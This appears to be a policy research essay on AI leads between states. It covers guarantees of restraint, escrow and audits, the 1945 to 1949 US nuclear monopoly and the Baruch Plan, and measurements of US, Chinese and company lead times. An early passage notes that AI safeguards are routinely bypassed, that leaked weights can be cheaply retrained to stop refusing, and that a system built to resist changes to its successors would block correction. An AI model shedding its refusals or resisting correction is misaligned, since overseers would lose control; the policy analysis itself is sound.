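The most reassuring promise would be one the leader could not break. Patell and Guest use the term *foreclosure guarantee* for a step that makes it very difficult or impossible for the leader to threaten its rivals' survival later. The leader could build only AI systems that lack the relevant abilities, such as designing new kinds of weapons or carrying out devastating cyberattacks. Or it could build systems that have those abilities but refuse to use them, even if its own government asks.

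Developers can't yet guarantee either. Users keep getting AI systems to do things the developers tried to prevent. Dangerous abilities may also appear as a by-product of general ability, and developers would then have to find and remove them.

Even if the leader succeeded, the follower would have to be confident that the leader's known systems were safe and that there were no secret ones. Anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, can cheaply retrain it to stop refusing. The leader would therefore have to keep proving that nobody had altered the model since the last inspection.

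A third obstacle is that ordinary research can have military uses. An AI system that refused to design weapons might still help invent a material or a manufacturing process that the leader's engineers could use to make them. Preventing this would mean blocking a lot of useful science.

A safe AI system could also help to build an unsafe successor. Patell and Guest consider a system that would refuse to work on any successor that lacked the same guarantee, with the same rule binding every later generation. They think this would be extremely hard to build and dangerous if it worked. Developers want to be able to correct an AI system whose goals turn out to be wrong, and this design would deliberately prevent some corrections. Someone could also use the method to make bad principles permanent.

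### Steps a government could take soon

A government can use weaker versions of these ideas as signals. The United States, which has already promised in the UN Charter to respect other countries' sovereignty, could require developers to write the same commitment into their *model specifications*, the documents that set out how an AI system should behave. If the law also required audits and a public process for changing the specification, a president would face some delay and embarrassment in removing the clause. These requirements would tie the president's hands, although the penalty is small.

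Limits built into AI chips would be harder to remove. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* describes reprogrammable devices that could cap the size of a training run or require safety tests before a developer trains a very large model. The article calls this technically feasible, but Patell and Guest cite an estimate that the technology may take several years to develop. A cap on training also would not restrict weapons the leader had already invented with AI.

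Patell and Guest suggest that Congress could demand a say before any first strike, meaning an attack designed to prevent or severely limit retaliation. The wording would matter a great deal. A 2014 bill required consultation only over combat that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, but an attack with AI-designed weapons might involve no soldiers and be over in hours.

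Congress could also insist on closer oversight of secret weapons programmes. But new rules for AI-designed weapons might convince a rival that such weapons were coming, and so increase the fear the rules were meant to reduce.

### Escrow, shields and automatic penalties

Patell and Guest also discuss three more drastic mechanisms. They think the United States is very unlikely to accept them today, and that it is far from obvious that the country should.

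In an escrow arrangement, the leader hands assets to a third party and loses them if it breaks its promise. This is a reducible cost, meaning that the leader can recover it by keeping the promise. But if the assets are returned on a fixed date, an aggressive leader can wait until then and attack the next day. AI chips might solve this problem, because the leader could use them over the internet while keeping them indefinitely in a country it doesn't control. If the leader attacked anyone, the host country could seize or destroy the chips.

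Choosing the amount is harder, since a deposit that looks enormous now may look trivial after rapid economic growth. Patell and Guest suggest increasing it over time, or depositing things that AI could not make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts. A dominant leader might take its deposit back by force, but it would have to strike the host at the same time as the follower, which is harder than striking the follower alone.

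*Active shields* are weapons that can fire only in response to an attack, an idea that Patell and Guest take from the engineer Eric Drexler's 1987 book on nanotechnology. They would have to make up a large part of the leader's arsenal, or the leader could attack with the rest. Each side would also have a reason to fool them. The leader might fake an attack on itself to unlock its weapons, and the follower might hide a real attack to keep them locked. A simpler limit, such as a missile that disables itself over the follower's territory, would be more reliable because the missile only has to detect its location, not who started the war.

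Under *automatic degradation*, some of the leader's key assets, such as the power supply to its military data centres, shut down if there is good evidence that it has launched a first strike. The nearest precedent is the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. Any participant could report a serious violation, and UN sanctions would then return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. But powerful countries designed that penalty to constrain a weaker one. A leader would be much more reluctant to accept a device that could cripple its own forces, particularly since a rival might trigger it with forged evidence. The leader could also build new systems that the device did not cover.

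### When partial reassurance is enough

Patell and Guest conclude that restraint is hard to make credible if a rival is very confident that the United States will become dominant and would use its dominance to threaten the rival's survival. Even then, they think it might be possible with technical breakthroughs and a lot of political effort. Making restraint credible is much easier if the rival has realistic doubts, because the United States then only has to keep the rival's fear below the level at which it would attack.

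In the example, a follower with the same three 50–50 doubts as before sees a 12.5% risk of exploitation, which is above the 7.4% threshold, so it attacks. To prevent this, the leader has to lower the follower's estimate of the chance that the leader would exploit its dominance from 50% to just under 30%. If the follower were certain that dominance was coming, the leader would have to lower that estimate to 7.4%.

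The penalty also doesn't have to stop every aggressive government. The follower can't know exactly how much an aggressive government would gain from dominance, and a moderate penalty might stop those that would gain least. If it stopped half of them, the risk would fall from 12.5% to about 6%, and the follower would wait. The leader could also get the follower to wait by giving it more in the first period, since the follower tolerates a risk of about 30% if it gets all 100 units then.

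This is a good argument for combining several weak measures, as Patell and Guest recommend. But if AI progress convinces the follower that dominance is possible and close, measures that were strong enough a year earlier may then be too weak. The leader should therefore strengthen them before its advantage becomes obvious.

### Inspecting the leader

AI verification tools could help if the leader let others use them to inspect its AI. A leader might refuse inspection because inspectors could learn how to build equally capable AI. A confidential auditor like Rowstron's prototype reduces that risk because its answers reveal little. It could check whether a model's specification still contained the sovereignty clause, whether the model followed that clause in tests, and whether the weights had changed since the last inspection.

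The audits would not need to be perfect. Suppose an audit catches an aggressive leader's preparations with probability *a*, early enough for the follower to attack and lose only 20. If the follower starts with a 12.5% fear of exploitation, its expected loss from waiting is

0.125 × [20*a* + 270(1 − *a*)].

This is no more than 20 when *a* is at least 44%. If the follower is sure dominance is coming and thinks the leader is equally likely to be restrained or aggressive, *a* must be at least 92%.

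Reaching even 44% could be difficult. An auditor may miss undeclared data centres and cannot know what future officials will decide. The leader is also likely to be better than anyone at deceiving AI systems, and it may have built the auditor. The follower would do better to bring a simpler model that it understands, or to build one jointly with the leader.

Reprogrammable chips raise a similar problem. If the leader can change the chips' limits on its own, the follower still relies on the leader's word. Each side would need to hold a key, so that neither could change the limits without the other.

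The leader would have to accept all this before it became dominant, while the follower could still respond. It would give up some of its advantage in return for security it might think it could soon get by other means. The United States and the Soviet Union had a similar disagreement about timing over the Baruch Plan of 1946, the American proposal for international control of atomic energy.

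## How much did the nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949 gain the United States?

The nuclear monopoly won the United States few concessions from the Soviet Union. It probably made Soviet leaders more careful to avoid a war, and it let the United States protect Western Europe with far fewer soldiers. But it also made Stalin less willing to compromise, and he had his own bomb within about four years.

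### Few bombs against a large army

The United States tested the first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own on 29 August 1949. For most of that period, the American arsenal was tiny. The stockpile figures below come from Avey's *The Soviet Union versus the United States*, and the war plans come from Bell's *The Foundations of a New World Order*.

| Year | Bombs in stock | Total explosive power (megatons) | Bombs that the war plan called for |
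|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0.04 | |
| 1946 | 9 | 0.18 | |
| 1947 | 13 | 0.26 | 34, on 24 cities |
| 1948 | 50 | 1.25 | 133, on 70 cities |
| 1949 | 170 | 4.19 | 220, on 104 cities |

Each plan called for more bombs than the country had. Delivering them would also have been hard. Until mid-1948 only 30 to 35 bombers could carry an atomic bomb, and they needed bases abroad to reach Soviet targets. In 1948 a crew of 39 took nearly two days to assemble one bomb. When General Curtis LeMay took over the bomber force late that year, he ordered a simulated attack, and no crew hit its target. Half the bombs would have missed by nearly two miles or more.

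The Soviet army had about 175 divisions and could expand to 320 within 30 days of mobilising. In March 1949 the British estimated that the Western powers could muster ten divisions. American planners expected the Soviets to overrun continental Europe in about six months. The United States would then bomb Soviet cities while it raised an army to retake Europe. According to Holloway's *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962*, a military committee concluded in May 1949 that atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union.

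The Soviet test ended the monopoly several years earlier than the CIA had thought probable, though 20 months after the Soviet government's own target date. Even then, the Soviet Union did not have enough plutonium for a second bomb until November 1949, or for a third until late December.

### Bargaining with the bomb in 1945

Some American leaders expected the bomb to let them dictate terms. James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, argued that it "might well put us in a position to dictate our own terms". Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, compared the American position to a royal straight flush.

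The historian Gar Alperovitz argued in *Atomic Diplomacy* that such hopes shaped American policy throughout 1945. According to a sympathetic review in the *New Left Review*, he held that Truman put off the Potsdam conference and then stalled there because Stimson had advised him to wait until the bomb was ready. Alperovitz also supported the view that the United States could have defeated Japan without bombing Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but needed the bombings to get a surrender on its own terms before a Soviet invasion took effect.

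Holloway, following the historian Barton Bernstein, thinks Truman's main purpose in using the bomb was to make Japan surrender, and that the hope of influencing Stalin was a secondary reason that confirmed the decision. Bell's evidence supports this view, because American officials had assumed since the start of the bomb project that they would use the weapon once it was ready. Truman therefore needed no anti-Soviet motive to go ahead. But Holloway and Bell agree that American leaders also hoped for a diplomatic advantage.

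The monopoly probably helped the United States in Japan. Before the bomb, the United States had expected to need Soviet help to invade Japan, and Roosevelt had promised Stalin territory and bases in return. The bomb removed that need. When Stalin asked for an occupation zone in Japan in August 1945, Truman refused, and the Soviet military ordered its ships and aircraft to stay away from the island of Hokkaido.

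In Europe the bomb seems to have had the opposite effect. The Americans hoped to find the Soviets more flexible when the foreign ministers met in London in September 1945. Instead, the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, took a hard line to show that the bomb did not frighten him, a policy Stalin called "tenacity and steadfastness". The talks broke down over Romania and Bulgaria.

That was a reasonable way to bargain. If Stalin had given way on Romania because of the bomb, the Americans would have learned that it worked as a threat and would have brought it up again over Poland or Germany. With each concession he would have lost more than the matter in dispute, so he had reason to refuse even terms he might have accepted from a country without nuclear weapons.

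### From Eastern Europe to Berlin

The monopoly did not loosen Stalin's hold on Eastern Europe. By 1949 communist governments ruled Poland, Hungary, Czechoslovakia, Romania and Bulgaria. The United States tried to weaken them with propaganda, sabotage and support for resistance groups, but this was harder than its officials had hoped.

The Soviet Union was more willing to back down outside the area its army controlled. It kept troops in Iran after the agreed deadline of 2 March 1946, but withdrew them by May. Holloway finds that Truman made no explicit nuclear threats against the Soviet Union, so Truman's claim after leaving office that such a threat had forced the Soviets out of Iran is doubtful. Iran had also taken its complaint about the troops to the United Nations. Later in 1946 the Soviet Union demanded a new treaty on the Turkish Straits, then let the matter drop.

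The Berlin blockade was the hardest test of the monopoly. In June 1948 the United States, Britain and France were preparing to create a West German state, and they announced a new currency for their occupation zones. Stalin feared that a revived Germany would join a Western bloc against him. By 24 June Soviet forces had cut all road, rail and water routes to the western sectors of Berlin, which lay deep inside the Soviet zone. Stalin hoped either to stop the new state or to push the Western powers out of the city. He began the blockade while his scientists were still developing a bomb.

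Even so, the Soviets ran the blockade very cautiously. They tried smaller restrictions first. They left the air routes open, did not jam Western radar, and kept working with Western officials at the centre that managed the flights. They let a good deal of food and coal from their own zone into the western sectors, and made no preparations for a wider war. After 11 months and more than 200,000 Western flights, Stalin lifted the blockade in exchange for another meeting of foreign ministers. The Western powers kept their access to Berlin and went ahead with the West German state.

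Avey argues that fear of the bomb helps explain this caution. Andrei Gromyko, later the Soviet foreign minister, recalled that the General Staff worried about what even 10 or 15 bombs could do to Soviet cities. On 30 June 1948, six days into the full blockade, the Soviet leadership approved new air defences, mainly for Moscow. After the 1949 test, Stalin said that if the Soviet bomb had come a year or so later, the Americans might have "tested" one on the Soviet Union.

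Avey concedes there is little direct evidence that Soviet leaders discussed a nuclear attack when they made decisions about Berlin. They had other reasons to avoid a war, since the German invasion had devastated their country and the American economy was nearly three times as large as theirs. The only American nuclear signal of the crisis, the dispatch of 60 B-29 bombers to Britain in July, apparently had no effect. None of the bombers could carry an atomic bomb, and the Soviets probably knew it.

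Stalin acted cautiously in many places during the monopoly. Until the autumn of 1947 he told the French and Italian communists to work within coalition governments, and he gave the Greek communists little help. The bomb probably contributed to that restraint. It may also have helped keep the Soviets from shooting at the Berlin airlift, but the airlift itself defeated the blockade.

### Cheaper promises to allies

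The United States gained more from the bomb in its dealings with friendly countries. Bell finds that the bomb made American policy more ambitious, mainly by replacing soldiers. American forces shrank from over 12 million in 1945 to about 1.5 million in 1947, and military spending fell to about a sixth of its wartime level. Yet over the same few years the United States took on the defence of Western Europe, which it formalised in the North Atlantic Treaty of April 1949.

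Without the bomb, the United States would have had to choose between keeping a huge army and giving up many of its new commitments. Defence Secretary James Forrestal wrote in 1947 that the country was taking "a calculated risk" by spending less on defence than its generals wanted. He thought American sea power, industry and sole possession of the bomb largely offset that risk. The savings helped pay for the Marshall Plan, which spent $130 billion in 2016 dollars on rebuilding Western Europe.

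It is hard to know how much of this depended on the bomb. The United States came out of the war as by far the strongest country and would have played a larger role anyway. Its officials began planning a network of overseas bases in 1943, two years before the first test. The strongest argument for the bomb's importance is cost, because the United States was rapidly sending its soldiers home and could hardly have defended Europe by other means.

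So the monopoly supported cooperation with allies. Western Europe got protection and money, and the United States got partners and bases. The Soviet Union saw these agreements as a threat. The prospect of West Germany in an American bloc alarmed Stalin enough that he risked the Berlin crisis.

### Do nuclear threats work?

Political scientists disagree about whether nuclear weapons generally help countries get concessions. Sechser and Fuhrmann, in *Standoffs*, studied 210 cases between 1918 and 2001 in which a state demanded something and threatened force if it did not get it. Their results, summarised in the Arms Control Association's *The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats*, suggest that nuclear weapons do not help.

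| State making the threat | Threats that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Any state with nuclear weapons | 20% |
| Any state without them | 32% |
| Nuclear state facing a target without nuclear weapons | 16% |

Sechser and Fuhrmann think the reason is that a nuclear attack would rarely gain the attacker more than it lost, and the target knows this. Nuclear weapons are also no use for seizing a city or a province intact. Both scholars accept that nuclear weapons help a country defend itself. The Stimson Center's *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter* (2026) similarly distinguishes preventing a catastrophe from extracting concessions.

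The political scientist Matthew Kroenig reached a different conclusion from Sechser and Fuhrmann, whose study appeared in the same January 2013 journal issue (CNAS 2014). He looked at crises between nuclear-armed states and found that the side with the larger arsenal got its way about half the time, and the other side less than a fifth of the time. He defended the finding on the blog Duck of Minerva, where he wrote that it also held in a sample of all states.

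Much of the dispute is about the data. Kroenig used a well-known database of international crises, but Sechser and Fuhrmann point out that about 85% of its entries involve no coercive threat. Studies that use such databases often count the 1991 Gulf War as an American victory, even though Iraq ignored the American threat and the United States had to fight. Sechser and Fuhrmann's figures have problems too, because nuclear states succeeded in only ten of about 50 attempts, and a handful of cases could change the result.

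Success rates can also hide an advantage. Suppose a strong state demands 90 units, a weak state demands 30, and each gets what it demands half the time. The strong state gains 45 units on average and the weak one 15. A post on Duck of Minerva uses a similar example to argue that we can't measure the coercive power of nuclear weapons by counting successful threats.

States also choose which disputes to enter. Downes and Glaser (2026), in *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats*, argue that both camps give this too little weight. A state that enters a crisis it could have avoided probably has a good chance of winning, so the record will show a mix of successes and failures even if nuclear weapons matter a lot. In a 2024 draft, *Compelling with the Bomb*, they put the success rate of nuclear threats at 30%.

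Stalin's behaviour fits this argument. He gave up on Hokkaido, where American forces were strong, and challenged the Western powers in Berlin, where they depended on routes through his territory. A list of crises would include Berlin but probably leave out Hokkaido, and so would understate what the monopoly gained the United States.

The monopoly did not make other countries obedient. Avey, in *Tempting Fate*, counts 16 wars between nuclear and non-nuclear states from 1945 to 2010, and 19 in which neither side had nuclear weapons. He argues that a non-nuclear state can challenge a nuclear one by limiting its actions so that a nuclear attack would not be worthwhile. A strong state such as the Soviet Union has to be especially careful because it poses a greater danger.

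### Why there was no preventive war

The late 1940s seem like an obvious time for a leading country to fight to keep a monopoly. Some prominent people thought the United States should at least threaten to. The best known was the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who wanted it to use its temporary superiority to impose disarmament on everyone else.

Scholars still disagree about whether Russell advocated preventive war or only the threat of it. Perkins, in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*, finds that Russell publicly supported a form of preventive war. *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?* replies that Russell wanted a conditional threat to avoid war. The political scientist George Quester's book *Nuclear Monopoly* takes Russell's proposal seriously. *A-Bomb Monopoly and Centenary*, Blackwell's review of the book, says that Russell would have been prepared to carry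 out the threat.

Quester also names as advocates of preventive war Winston Churchill, then out of office, the mathematician John von Neumann, and Leslie Groves, the general who had run the American bomb project. General Orvil Anderson taught the idea at the Air War College for years. Gentile finds that it became widespread among American planners, but that they were often cryptic about it because Americans believed their country never struck first.

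The Office of Net Assessment's *Historical Trends on Preemption* (2008), a report for the Pentagon, works through the possible reasons why the government never seriously considered the idea. The published copy blacks out the author's name, but its chapter titles match those of Quester (2009), in *Preemption, Prevention and Proliferation*. It accepts that each practical reason played some part, but finds none of them sufficient:

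- **Washington thought it had more time.** Many scientists expected a Soviet bomb to take about ten years. The report answers that governments today worry about nuclear programmes that are just as far from success.
- **The United States had too few bombs.** It could have spent more on making them.
- **The Soviet army could have taken Western Europe.** If the monopoly was what made that danger tolerable, the United States had even more reason to preserve it.
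- **Bombing could not force a surrender.** Japan had just surrendered after two atomic bombs, and Stalin was privately very worried.

The report concludes that moral aversion mattered most. Americans did not see themselves as people who started wars, especially so soon after Pearl Harbor.

This probably gives the practical reasons too little weight, because they were much stronger together. An attack in 1948 would have relied on 50 bombs, carried by crews that missed their targets by miles, and the Soviet army might have occupied Paris in response. Building a larger force would have taken years, while the Soviet Union came closer to having its own bomb. By the time the United States had 170 bombs, the monopoly was nearly over. Quester himself doubted that a preventive war would have solved the problem for good.

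The case also limits what we can learn from the theory of preventive action. The theory suggests that a state about to lose its advantage will be tempted to fight to keep it, but the state must first know that the loss is near, and American leaders didn't know.

### The Baruch Plan

The United States offered to give up its monopoly, but only as the last step of a long process. In March 1946 a group led by Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, and David Lilienthal, who ran a public power company, published a plan for international control of atomic energy. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that designed the bomb, shaped much of the plan.

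The Acheson-Lilienthal report argued that inspectors could not reliably police national nuclear industries, because a plant that makes fuel for power can also make material for bombs. It proposed that an international authority own or control the dangerous operations, from uranium mines to plutonium plants. Countries could still do safer work, such as research with small reactors. Uranium mining by any government would then be a clear warning, whatever reason the government gave. The authority would also spread its plants among several countries, so that no country could gain a decisive lead by seizing the ones on its soil.

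Bernard Baruch, a financier chosen by Truman, presented an American proposal to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. He kept most of the report's ideas but added swift punishment for violators, and insisted that no country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment. Five days later, Gromyko proposed that all countries first sign a ban on nuclear weapons and destroy their stocks within three months.

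| | Baruch Plan | Soviet proposal |
|---|---|---|
| First | Countries accept international control of mines and plants, with inspections | Countries ban the bomb, and the United States destroys its stock |
| Later | The United States shares its knowledge in stages, then gives up its bombs | Countries work out how to check compliance |
| Punishing violators | No veto | The veto stays |
| More exposed if the process stops halfway | Soviet Union | United States |

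Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union was willing to go first. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory and given up its bomb project while the United States still had bombs. If the Americans had then found a reason to keep them, the Soviets would have had no good response. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would have destroyed its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was secretly building some.

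The Soviet Union had other objections. Inspectors would have seen how weak the country was after the war and where its most important factories were. American allies would have held a majority in the new authority, which would have controlled part of the Soviet economy. Even after giving up its bombs, the United States would still have known how to build them, which the Soviet Union did not yet know. In 1947 the Soviets offered regular inspection of declared plants, but the Americans thought that would do too little to find undeclared ones.

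The UN commission approved the American approach on 30 December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan could not go ahead without Soviet agreement, and the talks eventually failed.

The United States would probably have honoured the plan if the Soviets had accepted it, because the plan protected the American advantage until the end. It was much less willing to offer terms that Stalin might have accepted. The Acheson-Lilienthal report seems to have been a sincere attempt at international control, and Avey writes that Truman hoped for some form of it. But Truman told Baruch that July that the United States should not throw away its gun until it was sure that others could not arm against it. The same month, the United States tested two atomic bombs in the Pacific.

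Better terms might not have helped either. On 20 August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke, Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build the bomb. A government that saw the American bomb as a great danger had little reason to stop its own programme in return for a promise the Americans could later withdraw.

### Shutting out an ally

The United States also kept its nuclear secrets from Britain, which had helped to build the bomb. Britain had put aside its own project in 1943 to join the American one as a junior partner. At Quebec in 1943 and Hyde Park in 1944, Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that neither country would use the bomb against a third country without the other's consent, and that they would keep cooperating after the war.

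Congress knew almost nothing of these secret agreements. On 1 August 1946, Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, also called the McMahon Act. It put nuclear technology under tight government control and barred sharing most nuclear information with any foreign country. Britain had little power to object, because its economy depended on American support. Bell therefore thinks the United States could have freed itself from the wartime agreements even without the bomb.

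In January 1947 the British government secretly decided to build its own bomb, which it tested in October 1952. In 1958 the United States changed the law that had shut Britain out and resumed close cooperation. The exclusion had made an ally pay to rediscover things the Americans already knew, without stopping it from getting the bomb. The Soviet Union, which had spies inside the American project, tested its first bomb in 1949, three years before Britain.

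Roosevelt may have meant what he told Churchill, but he died in 1945, and Congress, which had not heard of his promise, passed a law that broke it. Because this happened to a close ally within two years, a rival has good reason to want more than a promise from any leader that offers to share its technology.

### How a lead in AI tools would differ

The monopoly resembles a lead in AI coordination tools in three ways. The United States overestimated how long its lead would last. The Soviet Union responded by bargaining harder and hurrying to catch up. And the two countries could not agree on who should make concessions first.

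But a bomb is a weapon, while a forecasting or negotiating system mainly produces information. The United States could not credibly threaten to destroy Moscow over the government of Romania. A country with a better negotiating system can use it in every trade deal without threatening anyone, and collect small gains that the bomb never provided. A good forecast, however, would not have made Stalin afraid to interfere with the Berlin airlift.

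A lead in AI tools may also be harder to detect than the nuclear monopoly was. After Hiroshima everyone knew that the United States had the bomb, so Stalin could decide to show that it did not frighten him. Participants in Anthropic's market did not notice their losses, and a follower that likewise doesn't know it faces a better negotiator will not harden its position. But a follower that suspects the leader has such tools may copy Stalin and refuse reasonable offers, in case the leader has predicted how little it would accept.

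AI models are also easier to copy than the bomb was. Soviet spies obtained the design of the American plutonium bomb, but the Soviet Union still had to find uranium and build reactors and factories. A stolen AI model is a set of files that the thief can use as soon as it has enough chips to run them. The leader can also let others use a model over the internet without giving them the files, an option with no real equivalent for a bomb.

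Another difference is who owns the technology. The American government owned the bombs and the plants that made them, so Truman could decide what to offer Stalin. Private companies build most of the leading AI systems and sell access to them. A government that wanted to trade access for inspections would first need authority over those companies, some of which might already be selling the same tools to its rival.

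AI verification tools might have removed one of the Soviet objections to the Baruch Plan. A confidential AI auditor could have answered questions both sides had agreed on about a factory's records without revealing to the Americans where the factory was or how badly it was doing. But it could not have helped either side find an undeclared plant, and the United States would still have known how to build a bomb after giving up its last one.

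## How long could one actor keep such a lead in AI?

A company that releases the best AI model usually has between a week and four months before a rival matches it. The United States has a longer lead over China, roughly four to eight months. Both leads are short, but a country can keep renewing its lead. Chinese companies have matched one American model after another since 2023, and each time an American company already had a better one.

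### Between the leading companies

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, because models outgrow most individual tests within one to three years. According to its newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 points when it came out on 9 November 2026, beating the 169 scored by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on 17 November that OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied with Fable 5.2.

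Epoch AI finds that the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a 5-point lead equals about four months of progress. OpenAI can't have made that much progress in eight days, so it probably had GPT-6.2 Astra nearly finished before Fable 5.2 came out. If so, the record reflected who released first more than who was ahead.

Most records last longer than that one. According to Epoch AI's scores, rivals took between 23 days and about four months to match each record that a company set from August 2025 to April 2026.

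The ranking of models also depends on the test. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) puts Fable 5.2 first and GPT-6.2 Astra second. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) puts GPT-6.2 Astra first on a benchmark that covers fields such as chip design, finance and law.

### Between the United States and China

Epoch AI found in May 2026 that *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run, had been four months behind closed ones on average since January. Most of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so measurements of this gap overlap a good deal with measurements of how far China trails the United States.

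Individual measurements of the American lead vary widely. The table shows how long before each Chinese model's release an American model had reached the same level. For the Epoch index, this is the time since an American model first scored at least as high. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, compared models on 70 narrow cybersecurity tasks. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, used a broad set of benchmarks. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used the Artificial Analysis index.

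| Chinese model | Test | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Artificial Analysis index | 3.4 |
| GLM-5.2 | British cybersecurity tasks | 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | Epoch index | 7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | British cybersecurity tasks | 5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | US government benchmarks | 8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Epoch index | 8.5 |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | Epoch index | 4.4 |

Even a single test gives only a rough estimate of the lead. Epoch AI gives Kimi K3 a score of 157.3, with a 90% range from 154.7 to 159.7. Kimi K3 would be seven months behind at the bottom of that range and less than three months behind at the top.

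AISI found that the gap in cybersecurity, which was six to ten months for most of 2025, had narrowed to four to seven months. But Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a later result, from October 2026, that puts the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind in the same field. Epoch used a different test, so this doesn't prove that the gap has widened again. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the gap could reach nine months as the United States restricts chip exports and cracks down on copying.

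News reports often give the gap as a percentage instead. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cites the research firm Bloomberg Intelligence for its June figure. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state newspaper China Daily, put the gap at about 3% in October. A gap that small can still mean a lag of months. Kimi K3 was also about 3% below the top score on the Epoch index when it came out, and it was more than four months behind.

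Every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, according to Epoch AI. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. Even the longest gap is much shorter than the four years when only the United States had the atomic bomb.

### What a month of lead means

The same gap in points can convert to different numbers of months. Epoch AI puts the average gap between open and closed models at 8 points, or four months, but at 14 points a year, 8 points should take about seven months. Epoch also compares the gap to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

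The figures differ partly because progress isn't steady. The top score rose from 153 in November 2025 to nearly 162 in April 2026, a rate of about 20 points a year, so models that were 8 points behind in the spring were fewer months behind than the long-run average implies. Converting points to months at a fixed rate assumes that progress will be steady and that the tests measure what matters. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 doubts that Kimi K3's high benchmark scores show it had caught up.

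Saying that Chinese models are "months behind" also measures only how long ago American models reached the same score. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index 3.4 months after GPT-5.4 did, but by then Claude Fable 5 was already at 60. We can only guess when a Chinese model will pass 60.

A lead of a few months can still make a large practical difference. scaling01 estimates that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles about every four months. If so, a model four months behind can handle tasks only half as long.

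### What companies have not released

Nobody outside the AI companies can measure how much better their unreleased models are. Linford (2026), in *Anthropic opens Fable 5.2 as checkable proof reshapes trust*, reports that Anthropic released Fable 5.2 to the public but limited Mythos 5.2, its twin without the same safeguards, to vetted groups. DeepLearning.AI, an education company, notes in *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* that outsiders could not test the earlier Mythos 5 either.

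Safeguards alone can make a public model weaker. In tests by Artificial Analysis, Fable 5 passed about 8% of the tasks to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. A group with access to the unguarded version would have an advantage on tasks like these, even though both versions came from the same development work.

This hidden gap may matter more in bargaining than the gaps in public rankings. In the earlier game of Chicken, foresight needed secrecy, and a government that used an unreleased model to negotiate would have that secrecy. Its rival would be preparing for a weaker opponent than the one it faced.

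### How followers catch up

*"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) argues that a more useful question is what would happen if the United States slowed down. It distinguishes what China achieves with its own computing power, talent and data from what the country gets from the United States. The American contribution includes smuggled chips, espionage, researchers who return home, and *distillation*, which means training a model on the answers of a better one.

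They single out distillation because it may contribute a lot and could be easier to stop than the rest. But to earn money from its model, a company has to let customers use it, and some of them may be collecting its answers to train a rival.

American and Chinese laboratories also learn from each other. In *America First*, mtslive thinks Kimi K3 borrowed something from American models, but says Chinese laboratories pioneered several techniques that American ones now rely on. A leader that cut off all exchange might therefore slow itself down too.

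A lead is also harder to keep when there are many followers. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) counts three leading American companies against dozens of Chinese ones. If each of 20 followers had an independent 10% chance of working out a leader's new method within a few months, there would be an 88% chance that at least one did. Once that company published its model, the others could study it. These companies don't have to be rich. Z.ai had revenue of only $105 million in 2025, but CAISI judged that its GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out.

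Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the best models from a year or less earlier. A small country's foreign ministry with no data centre could therefore use a desktop computer to run a model that negotiates as well as last year's best.

### What could make a lead last

Computing power is the leaders' most durable advantage. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* reports that Anthropic spent over ten times more on it in 2025 than the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined, and that OpenAI was even further ahead. A company with less computing power can't run as many experiments, train models as large or serve as many users. Some trailing companies have made up for having less by using their chips more efficiently.

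A leader could also try to stop the copying. Suppose the leader gains 14 points a year, and the follower keeps pace by copying but would gain only 8 on its own. If the leader ended all copying, the gap would grow by 6 points a year, or about five months of the leader's progress.

We can use the same figures to answer tilmanr and Schaeffer's question. If the leader paused while 5 points ahead, a follower that could still copy the leader would catch up in about four months, while one that had to rely on its own work would need seven and a half. So a leader that wants to slow down for safety gains several months by stopping the copying first.

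Keeping the best model secret would stop distillation, but it would also mean giving up sales. It would work only if the other leading companies did the same. If Anthropic had held back Fable 5.2 in November, followers could have copied GPT-6.2 Astra eight days later.

### Do small leads grow?

AI now helps build better AI, so the company with the best model may also do the fastest research. Patell and Guest think a small lead could grow into a much larger one this way. Rendall and colleagues describe cycles in which AI improves the software, design and production of AI systems and chips, and better AI attracts more investment. They cite an estimate by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse that a century of technological progress could happen in a decade.

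Imagine that the follower always stays four months behind, but the pace of progress starts at 14 points a year and doubles every year.

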